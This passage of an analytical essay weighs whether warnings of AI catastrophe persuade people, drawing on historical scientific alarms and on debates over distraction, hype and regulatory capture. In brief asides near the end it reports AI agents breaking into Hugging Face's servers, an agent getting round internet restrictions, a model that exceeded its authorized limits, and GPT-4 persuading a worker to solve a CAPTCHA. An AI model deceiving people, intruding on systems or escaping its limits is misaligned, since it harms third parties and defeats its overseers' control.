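One reason is that the participants had heard about AI before the experiment. By October 2025, many Americans had come across the claim that AI might end humanity. If the claim had already persuaded everyone it was going to persuade, another message would add little, and a researcher would conclude that warning of extinction doesn't work even though it had worked earlier. The political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper call this problem pretreatment. It can also hide the fact that a warning has lost its effect, since people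 who are tired of it may once have found it alarming.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that a message's influence often weakened within weeks and that people who heard competing messages at different times tended to follow the latest one. An article that raises support for a law in March may therefore make no difference to a vote in November, especially if an industry group advertises against the law in October.

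On the other hand, repetition and conversation can make a message stronger. A person who reads a frightening article in an experiment usually can't discuss it with anyone before answering the questions. At home she might send it to her sister, who has seen something similar and now takes it more seriously. The gloomy climate message was the most effective at prompting this kind of sharing, so a trial that measures only the message's readers could miss much of its effect. People outside a trial are also freer to stop reading than participants who have agreed to answer questions.

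Long campaigns are better evidence than single texts, though it is harder to tell what caused their results. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran twelve weeks of television advertisements in which former smokers described their amputations, strokes and throat surgery. The advertisements gave a phone number or website for help with quitting. Tim McAfee and colleagues surveyed smokers before and after the campaign and found that the share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1 to 34.8 percent. They estimated that the campaign led 1.64 million more Americans to try to quit, and that at least 100,000 of them would quit permanently. The study had no comparison group of smokers whom the campaign hadn't reached, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

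Those advertisements combined a high threat with high efficacy, and they ran long enough to reach most smokers repeatedly. They show that frightening the public on a large scale can coincide with a great deal of useful action. But smokers who quit soon start to breathe more easily, which gives them a reason to keep going, while voters who help to pass an AI law may never find out whether it prevented anything.

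## What followed when scientists raised the alarm before

Historians can sometimes work out decades later whether a law against a future danger was necessary, though the voters of the time may never learn. Since 1945 scientists and engineers have raised public alarms about nuclear weapons, gene splicing, the chemicals in spray cans, the Year 2000 computer bug, and nanotechnology. This section compares who gave each warning, what remedy they offered, how the public, officials and other experts reacted, and whether the warning looks right today.

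### Fear and the atomic bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr began worrying about a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), he visited the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, and immediately thought about what would happen once the Soviet Union had the weapon too. After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb took the same worry to the public. They argued that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defense against it existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilization, according to Alice Kimball Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965).

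The scientists who warned about nuclear weapons wanted international control. In March 1946, the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of nuclear production.

The scientists and their supporters set out to frighten people into supporting their cause. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little". The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio program described an atomic attack after which nobody buried the dead and troops closed the city, and a *Reader's Digest* article described an imaginary explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing.

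In *Fallout*, the historian Paul Boyer (1998) argues that this campaign contributed to the arms race that the scientists hoped to prevent. Americans learned that the bomb was terrible, but not that negotiation was the way to escape it. When the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, most concluded that they would be safe only with more and bigger bombs than anyone else. President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. A year later Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, wrote that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred."

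This fits the research on efficacy. Ordinary Americans couldn't make Stalin accept inspectors, but their own government could build more bombs.

However, Boyer can't show that Americans would have opposed the hydrogen bomb if the scientists had kept quiet. The Soviet test was frightening on its own. Many of the scientists had begun to leave politics by 1947, more than two years before Truman's decision, and Boyer acknowledges that Soviet policy and anti-Communism also weakened their movement. Truman and a few advisers made the decision largely in secret, so public fear may have made the decision popular without causing it.

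International control also had problems that publicity could not have solved. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes. Under the version Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. The two sides haggled until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that radical control schemes can attract broad support, but that much of it may be tenuous or cynical.

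The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much more credit. In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner (2013) points out that Truman had called the bomb "the greatest thing in history" and had no plans to control it, yet public pressure soon led him to authorize the Baruch Plan. Wittner (2024) is more modest in *The Forgotten Element in Averting Nuclear Catastrophe*, saying that the agitation of the 1940s had "some impact" before the Cold War overwhelmed it.

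Wittner has better evidence for the effect of the next wave of protest. From 1954 on, scientists warned that hydrogen bomb tests were spreading radioactive strontium 90, which was turning up in milk and babies' teeth. President Eisenhower complained privately in 1958 that testing was "not evil" but people had come to believe it was. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that year. Testing resumed in 1961, but in 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later agreed that world opinion was the main cause of the treaty. Wittner was speaking to fellow campaigners, but officials like Bundy had no obvious reason to flatter protesters. Boyer, too, thinks fear of fallout played a crucial part in winning the treaty.

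Fear of nuclear weapons helped the campaign for a test ban, even if it harmed the one for international control. A test ban required much less of governments, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from far away. It also achieved less, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and went on building bombs.

Fear of nuclear war led Ronald Reagan toward both missile defense and disarmament in 1983. In March he undercut a huge campaign for a nuclear freeze by promising a shield against missiles. In October, according to Wittner, he startled his secretary of state by suggesting that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

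### The biologists who stopped work

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus, one that causes tumors in rodents, into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers had an easy way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) explains that some of them feared genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from the laboratory.

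Berg and others published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to stop the riskiest experiments. Many objected, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at Asilomar, a conference center in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume work under strict rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted many of these principles in June 1976.

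Unlike the atomic scientists, the biologists could carry out most of the remedy themselves, so they didn't need to frighten the public, but they alarmed some people anyway. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a new laboratory, warned that a microorganism could be as destructive as a monster. At the city's hearing that June, high school students sang "This Land Is Your Land" before the professors testified, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it. A panel of residents then studied the research and recommended letting it continue with extra safeguards. The city passed the first local law on genetic experiments. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the city's biotechnology boom, though having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped too.

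The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as the feared dangers did not appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). NIH scientists tested one of the fears by giving mice bacteria that contained the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and the mice did not become infected. Relaxing the rules was a further test, because if strict containment had been preventing disease, people should have started falling ill as laboratories abandoned it.

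The biologists had overestimated the danger, but their mistake did fairly little harm. It delayed some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's Harvard group had to take an experiment on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed. But nobody in 1974 knew that the experiments were safe, and the pause lasted only about seven months.

Critics object that the scientists kept control of the decision. An essay republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that the Asilomar model of self-regulation has "engendered reactive distrust" in the long run. The scientists at Asilomar did leave out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, two subjects that worried many outsiders more than laboratory leaks did. Cambridge is a better example of what the critics want, because residents there had a real say and then accepted the research.

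### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that spray cans could damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Many spray cans and refrigerators contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers liked because they are not flammable and hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realized that CFCs would therefore survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

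Americans began buying fewer spray cans before their government acted, which was easy because roll-on deodorants and pump sprays worked about as well. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers resisted wider limits, and they had a reasonable argument, since nobody had yet observed the predicted ozone loss. The US National Academy of Sciences also kept changing its estimate of the eventual loss, from about 7 percent in 1976 to more than 16 percent in 1979 and then to 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

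In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. Molina and Rowland had been right about the chemical, but the worst damage came much sooner than anyone expected and in a different place. Satellite maps soon showed the public an "ozone hole" over Antarctica.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed shortly before an aircraft expedition released strong evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. DuPont, the largest producer, announced the following year that it would stop making CFCs. It was already developing substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. Later agreements turned the cut into an almost complete ban. A United Nations assessment released in 2023 projected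 that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### The year 2000 and the countries that did little

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. On January 1, 2000, a program might therefore read "00" as 1900 and calculate that someone born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, but most organizations put off repairs until the late 1990s. By then people were warning of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control, and some were storing canned food. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at about $300 billion, and other estimates reach $500 billion.

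Very little went wrong. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* mentions satellites that stopped working for hours, but when managers of repair programs met later that month, they classed 80 percent of the reported failures as insignificant and only 4 percent as significant interruptions of service.

The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on the Y2K problem was wasted. Italy's official committee on the problem did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Many small businesses in the United States also did little. Neither Italy nor the small businesses had serious trouble. Quiggin adds that problems should have started to appear in 1999, when many organizations began their 2000 financial year. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35 percent of failures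 to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, so by that ratio none would fail in 2000. He thinks that for most systems, organizations should have waited and fixed whatever broke.

In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby (2001) replies that Italy was better prepared than it looked. Multinational corporations had been working with Italian utilities, but apparently nobody told the government. When the national coordinator asked the utilities about the problem, they told him, "It's been fixed." Organizations that started early had also published which equipment they found vulnerable, so latecomers could replace only that equipment. In Russia and Ukraine, American and European engineers helped repair the monitoring systems at nuclear reactors.

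Poorer countries also depended less on computers, as The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out. John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts might have wrongly assumed that other countries did business the way Americans did, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

Quiggin doesn't accept these replies. Italy was a rich country full of computers, and its old equipment should have made it more vulnerable. If organizations had to check every device, advice from abroad could not have saved them much work. If the advice did save work, Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, should have waited for it too.

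That last argument works for Australia but not for everyone, because somebody had to examine the equipment first. Quiggin explains more convincingly why organizations kept checking everything after learning that few devices were at risk. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure and perhaps sued, while one who overspent could say that the repairs had worked. Umpleby cites knowledgeable executives' spending as evidence that the danger was real, but they had reason to spend the money whether or not it was.

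Waiting to repair computers until they fail also works only if someone notices the failure. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, began miscalculating pregnant women's ages in January 2000 and so underestimated their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. It gave more than 150 women wrong results before staff found the fault in May. Organizations were probably right to repair the computers in hospitals, power stations and telephone networks in advance, but they probably wasted a lot of money on ordinary office equipment.

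### How to tell a successful warning from a false one

Jonas's defense of failed prophecies works only if the warning led people to remove the cause of the danger. The hardest part of checking this is finding out what would have happened if nobody had acted.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065. The chemistry is well supported. Researchers had measured the reactions in laboratories and detected the chlorine in the ozone hole. After production fell, chlorine in the atmosphere stopped rising and then slowly declined, and the ozone layer stopped getting thinner. The assumption about growth is less certain, because even without a treaty people might have given up CFCs after learning about the ozone hole.

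The year-2000 fault allows a more direct comparison, because some people did not make repairs. Suppose a company has 1,000 similar programs and repairs 900 of them. If 40 of the 100 unrepaired programs fail, we would expect about 360 of the other 900 to have failed without repairs. If only 5 of those 900 fail, the repairs probably prevented about 355 failures. But if none of the unrepaired programs fails, the warning looks false.

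But the company may have repaired its most vulnerable programs first, in which case the other 100 were never in much danger. Or the unrepaired programs may have worked only because they received correct dates from the repaired ones. Both problems apply to Italy. A fair comparison needs unrepaired systems that were just as vulnerable and did not benefit from repairs elsewhere.

Engineers could make that comparison by copying an unrepaired program onto a separate computer and setting its clock forward. Many did this before 2000, and some programs failed. These tests showed the fault was real, but they couldn't show whether thousands of failures at once would bring down a power grid. That possibility was the most frightening part of the warning, and the evidence for it is still much weaker than the evidence that CFCs destroy ozone.

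### Nanotechnology and the fear of public fear

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Their products might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread, and small groups could misuse them without rare materials or large factories. One of his examples was "gray goo", a swarm of tiny machines that would consume living things to make more of themselves. Joy proposed "relinquishment", in which scientists would stop pursuing certain kinds of dangerous knowledge.

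Few scientists or officials wanted to relinquish anything. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and leading promoter of nanotechnology, argued that self-copying machines of this kind were impossible and complained that talk about them was frightening children. In 2003 the US Congress authorized about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, including some research on its effects on society. Nobody has built gray goo, but Joy's warning isn't the reason, because hardly anyone took his advice. The warning hasn't been disproved either, because he gave no date and the machines he feared don't exist.

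Many nanotechnologists were more worried about the public than about gray goo. Arie Rip, the critic of the hype cycle, studied their beliefs in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). The nanotechnologists had watched Europeans reject genetically modified food and expected reactions to nanotechnology to turn from "wow" to "yuck" in the same way. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a blog post about Rip's work, insiders widely feared that a film of Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of tiny machines hunts people, would cause a major backlash. Rip called this fear of the public's fear "nanophobia-phobia".

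Surveys found very little for them to fear. In the first representative telephone survey of Americans on nanotechnology, published in 2004, the 1,536 respondents were on the whole more hopeful than worried and expected more benefits than risks. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing their privacy to tiny surveillance devices. Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005), in *Imagining nanotechnology*, found that 50 percent of Americans and 29 percent of Europeans thought nanotechnology would improve their way of life. Another 53 percent of Europeans said they didn't know.

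People who have barely heard of a technology can't be very afraid of it, so these surveys did not rule out a later backlash. In a later American survey, SCIMEP's *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (2015), 74 percent of respondents were still uninformed about nanotechnology and 59 percent did not consider it an important issue. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) describes an experiment in which people who read about the technology's risks and benefits divided according to values they already held, rather than all becoming calmer or more alarmed.

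Most people never heard nanotechnologists' reassurances, and they didn't panic either. This counts against any claim nanotechnologists might make that their reassurances prevented a panic.

The public did have a more ordinary concern. In a follow-up study, Jane Macoubrie, one of the two researchers behind the 2004 survey, found that Americans welcomed the possible benefits but worried about the lack of research on long-term health and environmental effects, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Public Attitudes* (2005). In the earlier survey, people had also doubted that business leaders would protect them from the risks. A researcher who avoided discussing safety for fear of causing panic would have left out what these people most wanted to know.

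### Remedies, evidence and agreement

| Warning | Could the people in charge carry out the remedy? | Had anyone seen the harm? | Did experts agree? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945–47 | Only if rival governments cooperated | Yes, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Mostly, about the danger | An arms race |
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | Yes | No | Mostly, about the need for rules | A pause, then rules that the NIH later relaxed |
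| Ozone, 1974–87 | Yes, with substitutes | Not until 1985 | More as evidence grew | A treaty and a near-total ban |
| Year-2000 fault | Yes | Yes, in tests and minor failures | About the fault, but not its scale | Large-scale repairs |
| Nanotechnology, from 2000 | Only by giving up research | No | No | More money for research |

In these five cases, people acted when they had a remedy they could carry out without giving up much. Visible harm doesn't explain the results well. It helped turn an American ban on spray cans into a worldwide treaty, but biologists stopped work without seeing any harm, and the destruction of two cities did not bring about international control of nuclear weapons. Expert agreement doesn't explain the results well either. The atomic scientists largely agreed about the danger and still failed, while the United States acted on spray cans when estimates of the damage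 were changing every few years.

Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, and five others might suggest a different one. It is also easier to see that a remedy was practical after people have carried it out. In 1975, for example, the CFC industry said replacing its products would be ruinously expensive.

People also acted on warnings that overstated the danger. Biologists built secure laboratories for experiments that turned out to be harmless, and companies replaced office equipment that would have worked well in 2000. People's willingness to act therefore shows that they found the remedy acceptable, but it doesn't show that the warning was accurate.

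## Does talk of AI catastrophe distract from present harm or serve the industry?

Critics who rejected the warnings about ozone or the millennium bug mostly argued that the danger was small. Many critics of warnings about an AI catastrophe argue this too, but they also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. They add that it helps AI companies by making their products look powerful and winning them rules that suit them.

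*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Bender and the sociologist Hanna, argues that talk of AI catastrophe both distracts from present harm and serves the industry. The book opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to machines wiping out humanity. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that leaves people in awe of the technology and too distracted to see its daily harms.

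Either charge could be true without the other. A professor with nothing to sell could distract legislators from present harm, and a company's frightening publicity could serve its own interests while starting a useful debate about deepfakes.

### Harm that is already happening

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters after a facial recognition system matched his driver's license photo to a surveillance image of someone else committing a theft. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a Michigan system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. One father had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him two years later.

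Researchers who study such cases objected when a public letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), Timnit Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

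They worried about responsibility as well as attention. If people imagine AI as a mind with its own plans, they may blame the machine for a wrongful arrest and forget the company that sold it and the police who trusted it.

Arvind Narayanan, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, made a related complaint in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. He said the letter described a speculative future version of each problem it raised and ignored the version already hurting people. AI enthusiasts can dislike the warnings for the same reason. *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defends rapid progress and says fear of speculative risks distracts from real ones.

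*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that anyone who says talk of extinction distracts from present harm has to show three things: that something happened, such as a rush of investment, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it took attention away from present harm. Investment did rise, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction.

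### What alarming headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts ordinary readers from present harm. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

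Researchers took real headlines and opening lines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results. One group read five about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about its immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none.

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" a problem. They then realized that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

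The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, they should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
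| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are increases, but only the first, +0.18, remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably look significant at the usual 5 percent level (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

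The fall of 0.42 fits the distraction charge and only just missed significance after the correction, but the third experiment, which had more participants, did not reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which allows for a small distraction effect but not a large one.

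In the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the two about equal in impact, which is odd, because the end of humanity would be far worse than biased hiring. Perhaps they gave extinction a lower impact rating because they didn't believe it would happen, although they were told to assume that it had.

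Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release than in the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems." A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true."

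The experiments can't rule out that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm, because a rating scale lets people rate every danger highly, while senators have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. The participants had also seen a year of headlines about extinction before the first experiment, so some may already have been distracted.

### Legislators, funders and editors

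*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi left open. These are also Hanna and Bender's main concerns. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), published in Scientific American, they accuse corporate laboratories of misdirecting regulators toward imaginary scenarios.

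Legislators kept dealing with present harm after the warnings of 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers software for hiring and policing as well as the most powerful AI models. In 2025 the US Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Funders stayed interested too. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on such things as democracy and workers' rights, and in 2025 a similar coalition promised $500 million.

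Britain provides better evidence for the charge. In 2023 its government held an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI and set up an AI Safety Institute. More than 100 organizations complained that the summit had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with a limited staff thus put some present harms aside in favor of what ministers called the most serious risks, though it also took on work against fraud and images of child abuse, which are present harms too.

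Warnings of AI catastrophe could lead editors to cover present harms either less or more. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that people are talking about existential risk again while AI is already helping to kill people in war. But the companies' warnings prompted the article, which also mentioned data centers, surveillance and military AI. Campaigners against present harms have probably not lost many supporters to the cause of preventing extinction, because warnings about extinction, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, "have not produced sustained mobilization".

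These examples don't show how much money or attention present harms would have received without the warnings. Even if the warnings did draw attention away from those harms, Roache, who defended speculation about future technologies against Nordmann, would say that attention should go to whatever matters most. People will call any attention to extinction a distraction or say it gets too little, depending on how likely they think extinction is.

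### Criti-hype

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. The critic accepts the seller's claims about how powerful a product is and then says this power is bad.

Raji and colleagues mention Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that claimed to influence voters using their personality profiles. Its product turned out to be "barely better than chance" at scoring personalities. Many critics had feared that the firm had learned to manipulate elections, and those who repeated its claims gave it free advertising.

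Criti-hype can also lead to bad laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley's worry that emotion recognition software could help governments identify dissidents with great accuracy. If the software can't read emotions, the more urgent danger is that police will trust its results and detain someone who only looked nervous. A law aimed at accurate emotion recognition would support the makers' claim that their software works.

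In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* (2025), Bender argues that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to kill everyone both describe it as powerful, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome.

Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives an example of how alarming stories can promote AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI published a "system card", a report on the behavior and risks of its model GPT-4. The report described how the model had persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, but it left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others retold the story. *Quanta* calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy" and says that companies publish system cards voluntarily. That was true in 2023, but California has required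 large AI developers to publish similar reports since January 2026.

"Criti-hype" is a fair description of the GPT-4 story because the missing details made the model look more independent than it was. But repeating a maker's claims is a mistake only if the claims are false. People who said in 1955 that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city were repeating its designers' claim, which was true.

Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that people who fear losing control of AI assume it already works well enough to carry out any clearly stated goal. That seems wrong, because a machine can be both powerful and unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. John Thickstun of Cornell University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, calls OpenAI's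 account of this "primarily a public-relations story", part of a campaign that began with its GPT-2 model in 2019. He says OpenAI describes its technology as dangerous to imply that it is powerful and worth investing in.

OpenAI may well have told the story to its own advantage, but it didn't invent it. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

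### Fear and favorable rules

Regulatory capture happens when a law or an agency ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. For example, an AI company might persuade the government that only a few careful firms can handle such a dangerous technology. The government might then require expensive tests, forcing start-ups that can't afford them to close. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to achieve regulatory capture, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

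The laws that AI companies have backed do not fit well with the charge that they warn of catastrophe to win regulation that would crush start-ups. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI later expressed support for New York's RAISE Act. The heaviest duties in the California law fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it mostly spares start-ups.

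Avoiding a stricter law is a more plausible self-interested motive for supporting SB 53. SB 53 is a mild law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and Anthropic said that it and other leading developers already followed many of these practices. A year earlier, OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill. A company might also support a mild law because it thinks the law is a good start.

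Conrad Stosz, a former leader of the US government's center for AI standards, makes a more specific complaint in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Anthropic, OpenAI cảnh báo rủi ro AI và thúc đẩy kiểm soát* (2026). He says the companies want to write the audit criteria and choose the auditors themselves, rather than accept more government oversight. This can be checked against the companies' proposals, and it would be a weakness in them even if everyone who made them were sincere.

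Companies and investors in the AI industry have different interests in public fear of AI. The same article reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, thinks there have been too many warnings about AI. Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have put millions of dollars into a political fund that opposes state AI laws.

### What the marketing account predicts

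If warnings of AI catastrophe were only marketing, companies would likely warn most when they needed money, describe dangers that made their products look impressive rather than faulty, and avoid giving up much revenue. People with nothing to sell would likely be less worried than people who own shares.

The timing of the companies' warnings is consistent with a commercial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary applications to sell shares to the public, and their warnings grew louder that summer. The AI critic Gary Marcus told the Daily Sabah that their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash. But the companies' systems were also becoming more capable and breaking into other organizations' computers during those months, so people who were sincerely worried would have spoken up more too.

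The idea that talk of catastrophe serves the industry fits less well with OpenAI's decisions to pause work and delay a release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the company paused much more of the work on its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorized limits in internal tests. Customers might be impressed by an AI capable enough to threaten the world, but they are unlikely to want one that ignores instructions on their own networks.

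The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI believed something was wrong, but weaker evidence that it was acting for the public's sake. A car maker that cares only about lawsuits will still recall a car with bad brakes. OpenAI has also used the pauses for publicity. When the Associated Press asked about the companies' motives, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the training pause.

| What companies did | Would a company do this if it cared only about profit? | Would a company do this if it sincerely feared a catastrophe? |
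|---|---|---|
| Warned of catastrophe before selling shares | Yes | Yes |
| Released new models every four to six weeks | Yes | Perhaps, if it thought less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead |
| Backed mild state laws | Yes, to avoid stricter ones | Yes, as a first step |
| Paused training after agents escaped their limits | Perhaps, to avoid lawsuits and blame | Yes |
| Shelved a model that exceeded its authority | Probably, because customers would complain | Yes |

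An action is evidence about a company's motive only if it is more likely under one motive than another. Suppose someone initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to care only about profit. If a sincere company would have a 90 percent chance of pausing and a profit-seeking one a 45 percent chance, a pause should raise the estimated chance that the company is sincere to about 67 percent (0.90 ÷ 1.35). A warning that both kinds of company would certainly give should leave the estimate at 50 percent. These numbers are invented, and real companies have mixed motives, but several of the actions in the table would hardly change the estimate.

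In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites better evidence from outside the companies, a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Sam Altman, for example, wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI that December.

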